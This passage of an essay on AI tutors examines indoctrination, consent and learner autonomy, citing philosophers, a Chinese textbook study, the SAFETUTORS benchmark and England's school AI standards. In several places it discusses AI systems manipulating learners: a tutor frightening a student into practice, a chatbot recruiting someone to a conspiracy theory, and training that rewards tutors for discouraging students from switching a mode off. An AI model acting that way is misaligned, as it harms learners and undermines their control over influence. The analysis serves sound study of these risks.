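The difference matters for AI tutors. Suppose a student believes whatever her tutor writes, but has no emotional attachment to it and would believe the opposite tomorrow if the tutor wrote that. On Callan and Arena's account nobody has indoctrinated her, but on Siegel's the tutor may have. A tutor that answers fluently for a year seems more likely to produce this kind of careless believer than a fanatical one. Developers should want to detect this problem whether or not it counts as indoctrination.

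Being open-minded isn't enough either. Siegel discusses the philosopher William Hare's example of a person who reasons "if p then q; q; therefore p". This is a fallacy. If it rains, the street gets wet, but a wet street may only mean that someone has washed a car. The person withdraws the argument as soon as somebody points out the flaw, so he is open-minded, but he still reasons badly. For Siegel, critical thinking requires both a willingness to consider reasons and some skill in judging them.

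Other people are willing to consider rival views but never come across any. Cardiff University's *What is Closed-Mindedness?* describes a hypothetical man who believes that poor Americans are simply lazy. He would gladly consider alternatives, but indoctrination keeps him from noticing them. Callan and Arena's definition doesn't clearly cover him, since no emotional attachment is stopping him, but Rebecca Taylor's account may. In *Indoctrination and Social Context* (2017), she argues that philosophers have focused too narrowly on one teacher and one pupil. She proposes looking at a whole system in which people with authority help to produce or reinforce closed-mindedness, and she counts damage to understanding as well as to knowledge. A student whose tutor, search engine and encyclopedia all run on the same language model could end up in the man's position even if no single answer closed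 her mind.

### Children who cannot yet weigh reasons

Small children raise a difficulty for every criterion, which usually takes the form of a paradox:

1. To weigh reasons, a child needs a language, some facts, and the habit of listening to an argument.
2. She can't get these by weighing reasons, because she can't do that yet.
3. Adults therefore have to give them to her in some other way.
4. If teaching that bypasses a child's reason is indoctrination, every upbringing starts with indoctrination, including the upbringing of critical thinkers.

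One reply is to accept the conclusion. Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, asks whether some indoctrination might be necessary or even good. If so, the word "indoctrination" no longer implies that something is wrong, and we need another word for what the conspiracy chatbot does.

Another reply rejects the fourth step. Richard Peters, an English philosopher, wrote in the 1960s that children enter the palace of reason through the courtyard of habit. Siegel's definition explains how starting with habit can be harmless. He counts a way of instilling beliefs as indoctrination only if it fosters a tendency to hold beliefs without regard to evidence. A parent who tells a two-year-old not to hit people "because it hurts them" is instilling a belief without his rational agreement, since he is far too young to follow the reason, but she is also showing him that rules have reasons. If she instead told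 him that only wicked children ask why, she would be teaching the same rule in a way that made it harder for him to grasp the reasons later.

Chris Ranalli defines indoctrination in terms of that second kind of lesson. In *Closed-minded belief and Indoctrination*, he argues that it works through "epistemically insulating content", meaning claims that it is wrong or foolish to consider the alternatives seriously, such as "Only a traitor would doubt this." An evaluator could look for such claims in a tutor's messages, which is far easier than measuring a state of mind.

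Sonia Maria Pavel thinks the paradox defeats the whole enterprise. In *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026), she considers what a teacher may put on a classroom wall. A national flag favours nationalism, and adding other countries' flags starts a new argument. A teacher in Idaho put up a sign reading "Everyone is welcome here", with raised hands of different skin colours, and was ordered to take it down as partisan. Bare walls also shape children. Pavel asks what it would mean for second-graders to be suitably open-minded about the flag when school is still developing their capacity to be open-minded. College students aren't in a much better position. Pavel became a philosopher after one early course, and suspects this was more because Socrates impressed her than because of any argument for the examined life.

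Her examples show that nobody can examine everything that has shaped them. But the examples are weaker objections to a modest version of the outcome criterion, which requires only that a belief be open to reasons once the child can use them. The seven-year-old doesn't have to be open-minded about the flag yet. And because closed-mindedness comes in degrees, a pupil can fall well short of perfect autonomy without having been indoctrinated.

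The modest version relies on someone explaining the reasons later. A parent usually has years to do this, but a tutor trained on single problems gets no reward for it.

Pavel also makes an objection that is harder to answer. Telling teachers to keep minds open doesn't tell them what to teach. They still have to decide whether schools should encourage patriotism, or how to present religion. She thinks accusations of indoctrination let people avoid defending their answers to such questions.

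### When a teacher may aim at belief

Michael Hand, a British philosopher of education, has defended Robert Dearden's rule for part of that decision. A teacher may try to get pupils to believe an answer if the evidence and arguments clearly favour it. If people could hold contrary views without going against reason, she should present the question as open and not steer pupils towards one side.

By this rule, a teacher may try to get students to believe the times tables and evolution, even if half the parents in town reject evolution. She may also try to get them to accept the rule "do not hit people". Hand argues that some basic moral rules are soundly justified because people who live together need them to avoid constant conflict. When she teaches patriotic history, she can present the date of a battle as settled, but Hand has argued that schools should treat whether to be patriotic as an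 open question.

The rule determines what a teacher may aim at, but not which methods she may use. If she teaches evolution by humiliating anyone who asks about gaps in the fossil record, her students may end up believing a true theory but being closed-minded about it.

One objection to Hand's rule is that people also disagree about what reason clearly supports, and whoever writes the curriculum will tend to find her own views well supported. A rival rule avoids this by treating a question as open whenever enough people disagree about it. But under that rule, a loud enough campaign could turn evolution into an open question, which seems worse.

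Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, who studied political discussion in American classrooms, prefer to ask whether a political question is still being debated in courts, elections and legislatures. If it is, they want students to practise deliberating about it as citizens do. Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith accept that rationality matters but think that Hand neglects the other aims of a lesson. They recommend "soft-directive" teaching, in which a teacher tells students which view she finds best supported and keeps the discussion going. That seems sensible for an AI tutor too, provided its answers distinguish established facts from opinions.

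A general-purpose model has some inclinations of its own about these decisions. For *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked a panel of 23 experts which principles an AI system should follow in teaching. He turned their 48 principles into 144 short scenarios, some consistent with a principle, some neutral and some contrary to it. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then had to choose between the scenarios in every possible pair, ten times per pair, for a total of 102,960 choices.

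GPT-5.1's choices were consistent. A model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, and GPT-5.1 broke this pattern in only 22 of 10,000 sets of three scenarios. It strongly favoured distinguishing facts from opinions and letting learners find a pattern for themselves. It rejected false balance (giving equal weight to unequal positions), and its least preferred scenario was presenting Western culture as superior.

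The experts were less united. When Autenrieth asked 17 of them whether an AI system should pass on values or stay neutral, 29.4% chose passing on values, 17.6% chose neutrality, and 52.9% thought both important. He concludes that the model takes sides where experts disagree. He is partly right, but rejecting false balance about facts is compatible with staying neutral about values, and Hand would recommend both. GPT-5.1 also had to answer "A" or "B" each time, so indecision could appear only as a split among its ten answers to a pair, which happened for about a tenth of the pairs. The study is also limited to one model, in German, and to choices between two descriptions of a lesson rather than actual teaching.

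Even so, a school that adopts such a tutor also adopts its inclinations about how to teach contested questions. Textbooks have always had different slants, but one model may teach in thousands of schools at once. China has given researchers a rare chance to measure the effects of one set of textbooks on that scale.

### A curriculum that changed political attitudes

Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese government replaced the politics textbooks in its high schools. The education ministry had written in 2001 that schooling should form a "correct worldview" in students. The new books had more about the rule of law as the source of the government's authority, orderly political participation under the Communist Party, and the dangers of leaving the economy to markets.

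Provinces switched in different years. Within a province, students who started high school one autumn had the old books for three years, and those who started the next autumn had the new ones. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, used this to measure the books' effect. They surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University in 2013, drawn from 29 provinces and four year groups. The estimate has the same form as the one for a tutor's effect:

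(later year groups − earlier year groups, where the books changed) − (the same difference where they did not)

This controls for lasting differences between provinces and for anything that changed students' views nationwide. The timing of the switch wasn't random, since richer provinces tended to go first. But attitudes jumped with the first year group to use the new books, and had hardly drifted before that.

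Students' attitudes on the government's main themes moved in the intended direction by about 0.10 to 0.20 standard deviations. Those who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery less common, and saw China as more democratic. They were also more doubtful about unrestricted democracy and free markets. Their trust in banks, foreign investors and other people stayed the same, so the books didn't make them more trusting in general. Some of the government's aims failed, as views on national and ethnic identity hardly changed and students became, if anything, less willing to put the environment first.

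Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates. If 60 students in 100 would not hold a view without the books, and the books persuade 6 of those 60, the persuasion rate is 10%. The median rate across their questions was 8%, and the rate was above 20% for more than a quarter of the questions. Earlier research had estimated a rate of about 3% to 8% for the American television channel Fox News.

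Students might have given the answers they thought safe, but the researchers point out that the survey was confidential, that its questions didn't look like exam questions, and that 65% of students rated their trust in local government at 3 or below out of 5. Only 18.6% of those invited took part, but a later paper survey of 347 students who had ignored the first gave broadly similar results on trust, bribery and markets, though not on democracy. Peking University students are unusually good at learning from textbooks, which could make the effect larger than elsewhere, and they have a reputation for liberal views, which could make it smaller.

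### What separates this from a learning gain

The new textbooks did well by the standards that apply to tutors. The study had a comparison group. The effect was still present in students who had left school up to four years before, and it appeared on questions quite unlike the ones they had prepared for. Its size was close to the 0.15 standard deviations that the adaptive Python course produced in Taipei. But Cantoni and colleagues conclude that an authoritarian state can "effectively indoctrinate" students, whereas nobody would call the Python course indoctrination.

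Part of the effect was ordinary learning. The word "election" appeared twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones, and students who had used the new books were more likely to know that China holds elections for village heads and local congresses. A student who learns about these real elections has some reason to think her country more democratic than she had supposed, so part of the change in attitudes may have been a reasonable response to new facts, though the study can't show how large a part.

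Trust in officials is different because questions about it have no correct answer. More trust may or may not be an improvement, depending on how trustworthy the officials are, which the survey didn't measure. A higher score meant only that a student had moved closer to what the government wanted, much like a higher score on the quiz about the conspiracy theory's doctrines. To call either rise a learning gain, one must judge, as Hand's rule requires, that the "right" answers are better supported than the alternatives.

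The survey also didn't include questions about why students trusted officials or what would change their minds. One student might trust the courts because she accepted what she read in the books, while another had thought about the new legal rules and found them convincing. By the outcome criterion, the books may have indoctrinated only the first student, but both would count as successes in the survey. The case is easier to judge by Snook's criterion, because the government announced which views it wanted students to have, although that isn't quite the same as wanting students to hold them regardless of the evidence. The teaching method was probably memorization. The reform was supposed to bring more class discussion, but students who had used the new books reported no clear difference in how their teachers taught.

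### Two students with the same score

The same gap exists in algebra, where the answers are certain. Suppose two students each went from 0.40 to 0.70 on the ten equations. A tutor has taught both that an equation stays true if you do the same thing to both sides. An examiner shows them x² = 5x. Both divide by x and get x = 5. The examiner then asks them to try x = 0.

One student sees that 0² = 5 × 0, so zero is also a solution. She works out that dividing by x is safe only if x isn't zero, and that her rule needs an exception. The other student agrees that both sides equal 0 but insists that 5 is the only solution, because the tutor said you can do the same thing to both sides. When the examiner asks why that rule should hold, she repeats it.

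A reward calculated from the ten answers is the same for both students, so training does not favour either student's lessons. If simply announcing the rule leaves more time for practice, and practice adds even one correct answer, training will favour announcing it.

A developer could add questions to the test, such as "why?". EDUARDO's tutor already asks students to justify their answers, though its reward doesn't grade the justifications. But a student can memorize an explanation as easily as a rule, and she could also memorize the best case for a rival view if the test asked for it. Callan and Arena note that indoctrinated people sometimes study opposing arguments closely because they want to win converts. Such a person would give excellent reasons for her belief and summarize her opponents' reasons fairly, but neither would change her mind.

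It is better to see what she does when someone gives her a reason to change it. An examiner could raise several objections to things she believes, mixing sound and unsound ones like the worked solutions that test her willingness to question a teacher, and record

revision score = share of sound objections she accepts − share of unsound objections she accepts

With invented results, four students might score as follows:

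| Student | Sound objections accepted | Unsound objections accepted | Revision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges them fairly well | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Never gives way | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Always gives way | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Considers each one but judges badly | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The last row describes the open-minded but incompetent reasoner from Siegel's discussion. Three very different students score zero, so a developer should look at both percentages as well as the difference between them.

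Like any test, this one needs new and varied questions. If every sound objection involved zero, a tutor could teach students to concede whenever they see a zero. A student who responds well to objections that are new to both her and her tutor has much of the ability the test is meant to measure, even if she gained it through practice. In a narrow topic such as linear equations, though, there may be so few possible objections that a tutor could drill students on all of them.

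Some doubts remain however good the questions are. A student may say she has changed her mind only to please the examiner. She may also revise her views on algebra willingly but refuse to reconsider her views about her country, because people are attached to some beliefs and not to others. Success in one subject is therefore weak evidence of success in another. A simulated student that accepts nearly every correction would be useless for training on this measure, because it may accept a false correction just as readily.

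Someone also has to decide which objections are sound. Anyone can check this in algebra, but for the Chinese politics course, the education ministry could have classed every criticism of one-party rule as unsound. A tutor would then have earned the highest revision score by teaching students to reject them all. The test makes a score more informative only where an honest examiner can mark it. On the questions that Hand would leave open, a developer shouldn't reward a tutor for getting students to either accept or reject a view.

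### Trust in the tutor's authority

The student who insists on x = 5 is relying on her tutor's word. Some of this reliance is unavoidable, since no one can check everything, but a language model answers confidently whether or not it is right. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 ways AI tutors can harm learning, grouped under 11 headings, and includes overtrust among them. Related entries include claims the tutor doesn't support and "over-smooth acceptance", where nothing prompts the student to weigh what she has read.

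They give the example of a student who is solving 3x + 5 = 20 and asks whether x is 2. A tutor could reply that x is 5 and write out the steps. It would be right, but the student would have to take its word for why 2 was wrong. If it asked her to put 2 into the equation instead, she would get 11 rather than 20 and know that 2 is wrong without trusting anybody.

Hazra and colleagues tested 11 models with questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. What they call "pedagogical" harm, which seems to include overtrust, occurred in 17.7% of cases on average in single exchanges and 77.8% in longer conversations. Larger models weren't reliably safer.

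These figures are weak evidence of how often harm occurs in ordinary use. The researchers wrote the questions to provoke bad tutoring, and in the longer conversations the simulated student pushed a little harder with each message. The increase therefore shows that tutors give way under sustained pressure, which real students also apply, but not that long conversations with cooperative students go wrong. The benchmark also grades only what tutors write, so finding out whether students come to trust them too much would take an experiment with people.

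One such experiment could reuse the mix of correct and faulty worked solutions. After a term with the tutor, some students would get the solutions from it and a comparison group would get them from a textbook. Researchers would record how often each group substituted the answer back into the equation before accepting it, and afterwards tell everyone which solutions were wrong. If students checked the textbook's solutions more often than the tutor's, the tutor would have taught them to rely on it, regardless of their scores.

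A student can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but she can't check a historical claim, such as one about the causes of a war, that way. The closest she can come is to compare it with sources the tutor didn't write. To avoid gaining more trust than it deserves, the tutor has to send her to those sources, including ones that disagree with it.

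## What it takes for a learner to sanction influence

A student who asks a tutor for help permits some changes to herself and not others. To tell whether she has sanctioned a particular influence, we need to know who authorized it, which change they authorized, by what means the tutor may produce it, for how long, and how they can stop it. A student's own request and a school's decision to adopt a tutor differ on every one of these:

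| Part of the sanction | The student asks for help with an equation | Her school adopts the tutor for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorizes | She does | The school, perhaps with her parents' agreement |
| Which change | She can solve this equation and others like it | Pupils learn the algebra in the curriculum |
| By what means | Hints, questions and explanations | Whatever methods the school has approved |
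| For how long | Until she finishes tonight's homework | Until the summer |
| How to stop | She closes the window | The school cancels, or a teacher excuses her |

Nothing in either column permits the tutor to make her fond of it. A tutor can also produce a change the learner has sanctioned by means she hasn't. In an earlier example, a tutor raised a student's scores by warning her that she would fail the year. She had asked to learn the algebra it taught her, but she hadn't agreed to be frightened into learning it.

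People rarely spell out all five parts. Someone who books a driving lesson expects the instructor to grab the wheel in an emergency, and nobody has to write that down. AI tutors are too new for people to have settled expectations of them, and even their developers may not know what methods they use. EDUARDO's developers found out only by sorting their tutor's messages after training. A school that wants to approve a tutor's methods should ask for that kind of analysis, because the reward doesn't specify which methods the tutor will use.

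### "She asked to be taught"

A developer might defend everything a tutor does to a student with a short argument:

1. The student asked the tutor to teach her.
2. Teaching someone changes her.
3. Anyone who asks for something authorizes whatever it involves.
4. She was entitled to make the request and understood it well enough.
5. She has not withdrawn it.
6. So the tutor may change her.

It is often unclear whether a learner has asked to be taught. "Help me with 5x − 3 = 2x + 9" could be a request for a lesson or for the answer, and many pupils use a tutor only because a teacher told them to.

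Teaching does change people, but "change" includes both understanding why 2x must be subtracted from both sides and coming to dread algebra. The premise is true because teaching involves the first kind of change, while the conclusion would permit both.

A learner who asks for help doesn't authorize everything that the help turns out to involve. A patient who agrees to a knee operation agrees to the scar, and to weeks on crutches if the surgeon has mentioned them, but not to a second operation that the surgeon thinks of while she is asleep. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, discusses someone who takes a job knowing that it will make her cynical. She doesn't want to be cynical, but she accepts it because she thinks the good she can do outweighs it. Similarly, a student can accept weeks of dull practice if somebody has told her to expect them,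 but she can't accept a side effect that nobody has mentioned and she has no reason to foresee.

Small children can't meet the condition about entitlement and understanding, and adults may not fully meet it when they ask for something they have never experienced. When the student types "just tell me the answer", she may be withdrawing her earlier request.

With these corrections, the argument supports the narrower conclusion that the tutor may teach her to solve equations of this kind, by means she could expect, until she withdraws permission. This covers an ordinary algebra lesson, but not everything a tutor might do over a year to raise her exam score.

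### Asking for something she has not experienced

In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that people face some choices without being able to know what they are choosing. An experience transforms someone epistemically if she could learn what it is like only by having it, as with a first taste of Vegemite. It transforms her personally if it changes her core preferences or goals. Paul's main example, having a first child, does both. Someone without children can't say how much she would value being a parent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience*, and if she has a child, she may judge the result by preferences she doesn't have now.

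Carel and Kidd (2019) argue in *Expanding transformative experience* that many transformative experiences are gradual and cumulative. The encyclopedia gives the example of love, which changes a life over decades together rather than at a first coffee or dinner. Similarly, a year of mathematics might transform a student who starts out wanting to finish her homework and ends up wanting to be an engineer, though no single equation would. A student may therefore agree to each session with a tutor without ever having agreed to their cumulative effect.

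Some critics think people know more in advance than Paul allows. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some idea of parenthood. A student who once hated fractions and now likes them has similar evidence about algebra. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a box that gives a good but indescribable experience to everyone who looks inside. It seems rational to look. Paul replies that people who decide this way rely on the value others found in the experience, whereas a choice about who to become should rest on their own assessment of its value.

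Other people's results are also hard to apply to your own case. Suppose a company truthfully tells a student that 70% of its users like algebra more after a year. If the figure is only 20% for users who start out anxious about mathematics, and she isn't sure whether she is one of them, she doesn't know that her own chance is 70%. Sarah Moss makes this argument about childbirth and other transformative experiences. A tutoring company should publish both figures, although the student still wouldn't know what her own year would be like.

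Paul's solution is that a person can choose a new life to discover what it is like and who she will become in it. Callard objects that this reason supports having a child and emigrating equally well. It is an even worse basis for authorizing influence, because it would permit the conspiracy chatbot's influence as readily as the algebra tutor's.

Callard illustrates her alternative with Bill, who has never cared for classical music. He takes a class in music appreciation, listens to a piece every night before bed and buys a subscription to the symphony. He suspects that music has a value he can't yet appreciate, and he does these things to learn to appreciate it, not to relax or impress anyone. Callard calls this aspiration and contrasts it with self-cultivation, in which a person changes to serve a value she already has. For example, Callard gave up vegetarianism because her relatives in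 Hungary kept cooking meat for her and she wanted to be a good guest.

A student who says "I wish I liked maths" because she needs it for engineering is cultivating herself, and can explain exactly what she hopes to gain. If she says it because she suspects there is something in mathematics worth loving, she is more like Bill, who could have said that he wanted to appreciate music but couldn't have described that appreciation. An aspirant can therefore authorize help towards something she can name but not yet describe, as long as she keeps judging for herself whether to continue.

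Aspiration also limits how a tutor may influence a learner. Callard, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, holds that a change is a person's own work if she changes because of what she takes to be reasons for it. A music tutor could play Bill a fugue, point out where the melody returns and ask what he hears the second time. It could instead compliment him whenever a fugue was playing, until the sound alone made him feel good. He might end up loving music either way, but the compliments give him no reason to love it. Callard's best teacher often answered a student's remark with just "Another sentence", which left the student to find the next thought.

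*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a hostile review of Callard's later book *Aspiration*, complains that her aspirants respect their pursuits without wanting to engage in them. Most people who come to love music probably enjoyed some of it from the start. If so, permission is a little easier to give, since Bill could like one symphony and ask for more like it. He still wouldn't know how much of his life music would eventually take up.

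Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommended approaching such decisions in small, reversible steps, as couples do when they live together before marrying. A student could likewise try a tutor for two weeks and then decide whether to continue. But she will have changed slightly by the time she makes each later decision. To guard against this, she could write down at the start what would make her stop, such as no longer trying problems by herself, and reread the list before each decision. She may have good reasons to revise the list, but she will at least notice that she is revising it.

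### Approval after the fact

A student who can't fully judge the influence beforehand can perhaps judge it afterwards. In his 1972 article "Paternalism", the philosopher Gerald Dworkin described parents' restrictions as a wager that the child will later recognize their wisdom. He called this future-oriented consent, because it depends on what the child will come to welcome rather than what she welcomes now. A girl who hates brushing her teeth will probably be glad at twenty that her parents insisted.

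But the man the chatbot recruited to a conspiracy theory is also glad, and so is Alice, whose assistant soothed her worries about her diet. In both cases the influence produced the approval that is supposed to justify it. Besides gratitude, Dworkin considered which restrictions rational people would agree to, and the justification here has to rest mainly on that question.

Sometimes a person would approve of whatever had happened to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses parents who must decide whether a deaf child should get a cochlear implant, usually before she is three. She will grow up in a hearing community or a deaf one, and either life will shape the person who later looks back on the decision. If she would endorse whichever choice her parents made, they can't use her later endorsement to decide between the two.

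John Christman proposed looking at how a desire forms instead. In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), he argued that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development when she attended to that process, or would not have resisted if she had. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. A student who reads through a month of coaching and sees only questions and explanations would probably not object. If she finds that the tutor timed its warnings about failure for the evenings when she was most tired, she might well object, even if she now likes algebra. The conspiracy theorist might approve of every message he received, but his approval wouldn't count if the chatbot had taught him to distrust anyone who disagreed.

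Conversations with AI tutors leave a complete record, so researchers could try a version of Christman's test. They could show students their own transcripts, explain what the tutor had been rewarded for, and ask whether they would have resisted its influence. They could then show the same transcripts to similar students who had never used the tutor. If the tutored students approved far more often, the tutor might have influenced their standards. But they might also have understood the benefits better because they had experienced them, as Paul would expect. A large gap would therefore justify further investigation but wouldn't prove manipulation.

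Nora Ammann, a researcher in AI alignment, applies a test while a person's values are still changing. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor hold back legitimate ones. She compares two people who come to love jazz. One keeps going to concerts because he suspects he is missing something. The other joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs on its members. Both end up loving jazz, so Ammann distinguishes the cases by how far each person directs the process and can slow, redirect or stop it.

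This test is more useful to a developer than the other two because it shows what to build, which is a tutor that lets a student see what it is trying to change and stop it. She then doesn't have to wait a year to find out whether she approves. Ammann offers the test only as a starting point. It can be too strict, since some worthwhile things are unpleasant at first and a person might sensibly choose a two-week course that she can't leave. It also doesn't establish whether the result is good, since the man could have sought out the conspiracy theory himself, read about it for months and been free to quit at any time.

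### "Just tell me the answer"

Suppose that on Sunday the student tells her tutor, "Don't give me answers this week, even if I beg." On Tuesday, after getting 12/7 and then failing again, she types "just tell me the answer". Alice gives her assistant similarly conflicting instructions in another version of the story by Carroll and colleagues. She tells it to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and help her order fast food.

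A tutor that respects the student's current wish gives her the answer, x = 4, perhaps after asking once whether a smaller hint would do. How she spends her evening is up to her, and she may know things the tutor doesn't. It could be midnight, the hints could be confusing her, or she might want to work backwards from the solution. But *An emancipatory vision for designing (generative) AI for learner flourishing* (Prieto and Dimitriadis, 2026) lists our tendency to take the easiest path in the moment among the causes of overdependence on AI. What she wants when she is tired isn't obviously more her own wish than what she wanted on Sunday.

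If the tutor treats Sunday's instruction as binding, it refuses. Dworkin's example of a binding instruction was Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged to be released. He knew what the Sirens' song would do to him, the order covered one short stretch of sea, and obeying his later wish would have wrecked the ship. In Derek Parfit's story, a young Russian socialist expects to inherit a fortune and fears that it will change him, so he tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. This example is less convincing because decades may pass before then, and he may meet good arguments against his ideals.

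The student's instruction on Sunday was as brief as Odysseus's, but much less is at stake. It should bind the tutor only if she foresaw this kind of request when she gave it, and if it has an end date and leaves room for things she didn't foresee. She expected to type "Just tell me the answer", so under a binding commitment the tutor should refuse and offer an easier step. If she writes that she is ill or no longer understands the hints at all, her instruction didn't cover that, and the tutor should help her in whatever way she now asks.

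An end date matters because an old instruction can hold someone back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a person whose values V adjust to her circumstances while an AI assistant pulls them towards its stored picture of her, M. Without the influence of friends and random drift, V changes at each step by

w(E − V) + α(M − V)

where E stands for the values that would suit her circumstances, w for how fast she learns from experience, and α for the strength of the assistant's pull. Suppose E is 1, w is 0.2, α is 0.3, and the assistant's picture never moves from 0. Her values stop changing when 0.2(1 − V) = 0.3V, which gives V = 0.4, so she never gets even halfway. If the assistant keeps updating its picture of her and her circumstances stay the same, both eventually reach 1. The model assumes this pull rather than measuring it, but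 it shows why holding a user to her past preferences isn't neutral.

If a student can switch tutor mode off, the tutor doesn't have to choose between the plan she made on Sunday and the answer she wants on Tuesday. While the mode is on, the tutor answers "just tell me" with a hint and a reminder of how to turn the mode off. If she turns it off, she gets the answer. When OpenAI launched a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, users could leave it at any point in a conversation. Using a separate switch gives her a moment to notice that she is abandoning her plan, and a one-minute delay would give her a little longer. A much stronger barrier would achieve little at home, where she can open another chatbot.

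The switch is the best default for a student old enough to run her own studies, and the tutor could offer a short binding commitment to students who ask for one. On Tuesday, the student should get the answer if she flips the switch, and a hint if she only types a request for it.

Developers also have to decide how switching the mode off affects the reward. Suppose a tutor has two students. One gains 0.5, and the other would gain 0.1 with the mode on but wants to switch it off. If a switched-off session counts as zero, the average reward is 0.3 when she keeps the mode on and 0.25 when she switches it off, so training favours talking her out of switching it off. If developers exclude her session, the average rises to 0.5 when she switches it off, so training favours pushing her to do so. The best option is to test both students later, whether or not they switched the mode off. That still rewards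 the tutor for discouraging her if she would learn more with the mode on, so the message about the switch should be fixed text that the tutor can't rewrite.

Permission should also end when the student no longer needs the tutor. Prieto and Dimitriadis want educational AI to give just enough support, with the goal, as in psychotherapy, that the learner outgrows it as soon as possible. For this student, the tutor might stop offering hints on equations once she has solved several alone on different days, and start again only if she asks.

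### Deciding for a child

An eight-year-old can ask for help with a sum but can't authorize a year of influence on how she thinks. Callard calls the usual arrangement the parental model, in which adults understand the value of an education and the child doesn't need to. She quotes the philosopher Harry Brighouse, who defends the model by arguing that anyone uneasy about judging what a good life would be for a child should be equally uneasy about making her sit in a school for seven hours a day. Callard thinks the model suits elementary school, but that teenagers outgrow it and it becomes disrespectful by college.

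Several parties could claim the right to decide for the child. Her parents know her best and live with the results, but they might want a tutor that makes it impossible for her to leave their religion. Her teacher knows what she understands and can see what the tutor does in class, but has thirty other pupils and may welcome any tutor that keeps the class quiet. The state can protect children whose parents and schools fail them, but China's government rewrote politics textbooks to make students trust its officials. The adult she will become has the most at stake, but no one can ask her yet.

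Joel Feinberg tried to protect the adult a child will become in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980). He argued that a child holds some rights in trust, which she can't use yet but other people can violate in advance. Injuring her legs now, for example, would violate her future freedom to walk where she likes. He discussed the Amish parents who won a US Supreme Court case in 1972 that allowed them to end their children's schooling after eighth grade. In Feinberg's view, an education that prepares a child for only one way of life closes off others before she can choose among them.

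By this standard, a school may teach algebra to a child who would rather not learn it, because algebra gives her more careers to choose from later. But the school must not use a tutor that leaves her unable to start a problem alone, even if she and her parents are delighted with her marks.

A child's right to an open future, as Feinberg describes it, can't mean keeping every option open, since a child who practises the violin for ten years gives up whatever else she could have done with the time. He also recognized the deeper problem that the adult is supposed to choose her own life, but her upbringing has already shaped the self that will choose. He answered that a child gradually takes more part in shaping herself, and that parents should work with the inclinations she already shows. A tutor could follow this by letting a ten-year-old choose which problem to try next and a sixteen-year-old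 choose when to see a solution.

These parties can divide the authority to sanction influence. The state can forbid certain means of influence everywhere, and a school can decide which algebra its pupils should learn. Parents should know what the tutor is for and have a say before anyone uses it to influence what their child values. The child should always be able to stop a session and ask a person for help, even if she then has to do the exercise another way. The need to keep her future open limits what all the others may permit.

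Parental consent is already a political question. In April 2026, the UK government was asked in a written question whether it was taking steps to ensure that schools and parents consented before primary pupils got the AI features in platforms such as Google Workspace for Education. In her reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education* (2026), the minister Olivia Bailey said that pupils' use of AI should follow careful assessment of its benefits and risks, and referred to the Department for Education's product safety standards.

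### The standards for schools in England

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out what the department expects of AI products that schools and colleges use in England. It is guidance, although parts of it help developers comply with existing laws. The current version, dated 19 January 2026, added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. Davies (2026) reports in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many of the additions reflect discussions with students. Pupils who can't individually authorize a tutor can still influence the rules for all tutors.

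The section on manipulation mostly restricts the methods a product can use to influence pupils. Products should not flatter users, mislead them, express unjustified confidence or tell them that their peers have already finished. They should not motivate pupils through guilt or fear, or threaten them with a loss. Small, open rewards such as a completion badge are acceptable if they have an educational justification. The tutor that frightened a student into practising would break the standards even though her score rose. So would a tutor designed to keep pupils talking to increase engagement or revenue. The section's opening sentence is too broad because it rules out "persuasive strategies" in general. Read literally, it could forbid a tutor from asking a student to put 12/7 back into the equation to convince her that it is wrong. However, the department's examples suggest that the phrase refers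 to pressure and deceit.

On cognitive development, the department expects products to give hints or partial steps first and more detail later. By default, a tutor should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. It should ask the pupil to attempt a step or explain what she understands, and show a full solution only after she has made a genuine attempt. It should also record when she relies on the system to do her thinking, for instance by clicking to reveal a solution, and report this to teachers.

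The student who typed "just tell me the answer" has made two attempts. Under these rules, the tutor could give her a few more detailed hints and then the full solution. If she had typed it before trying the problem, the tutor should have asked her to try first. Developers still have to decide what counts as a genuine attempt, since a student can type a guess like "x = 7?" without working on the problem. In *Call for Submissions*, the department and the University of Oxford are collecting examples of how such products might behave, to show what the standards mean in practice.

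A pupil has less control over the mode than the student at home. The department wants either friction or a teacher's approval before she can switch from coaching to a mode where full solutions are readily available, which is reasonable for a class of twelve-year-olds. The rule against worked examples is harder to defend, because some beginners need one before they can attempt anything. The standards allow exceptions in specific cases, such as reviewing what pupils already know, and a first lesson on a new kind of problem would be a sensible addition.

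The right to stop appears in the section on emotional and social development. It says products should not change how they respond when a pupil tries to end a conversation, and should not keep asking questions without a clear teaching purpose. They should also end sessions at a time limit that pupils can't bypass, though a teacher can override it and record why. So although a pupil can leave at any time, she can't authorize the tutor to continue past the limit.

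### Permission without openness, and openness without permission

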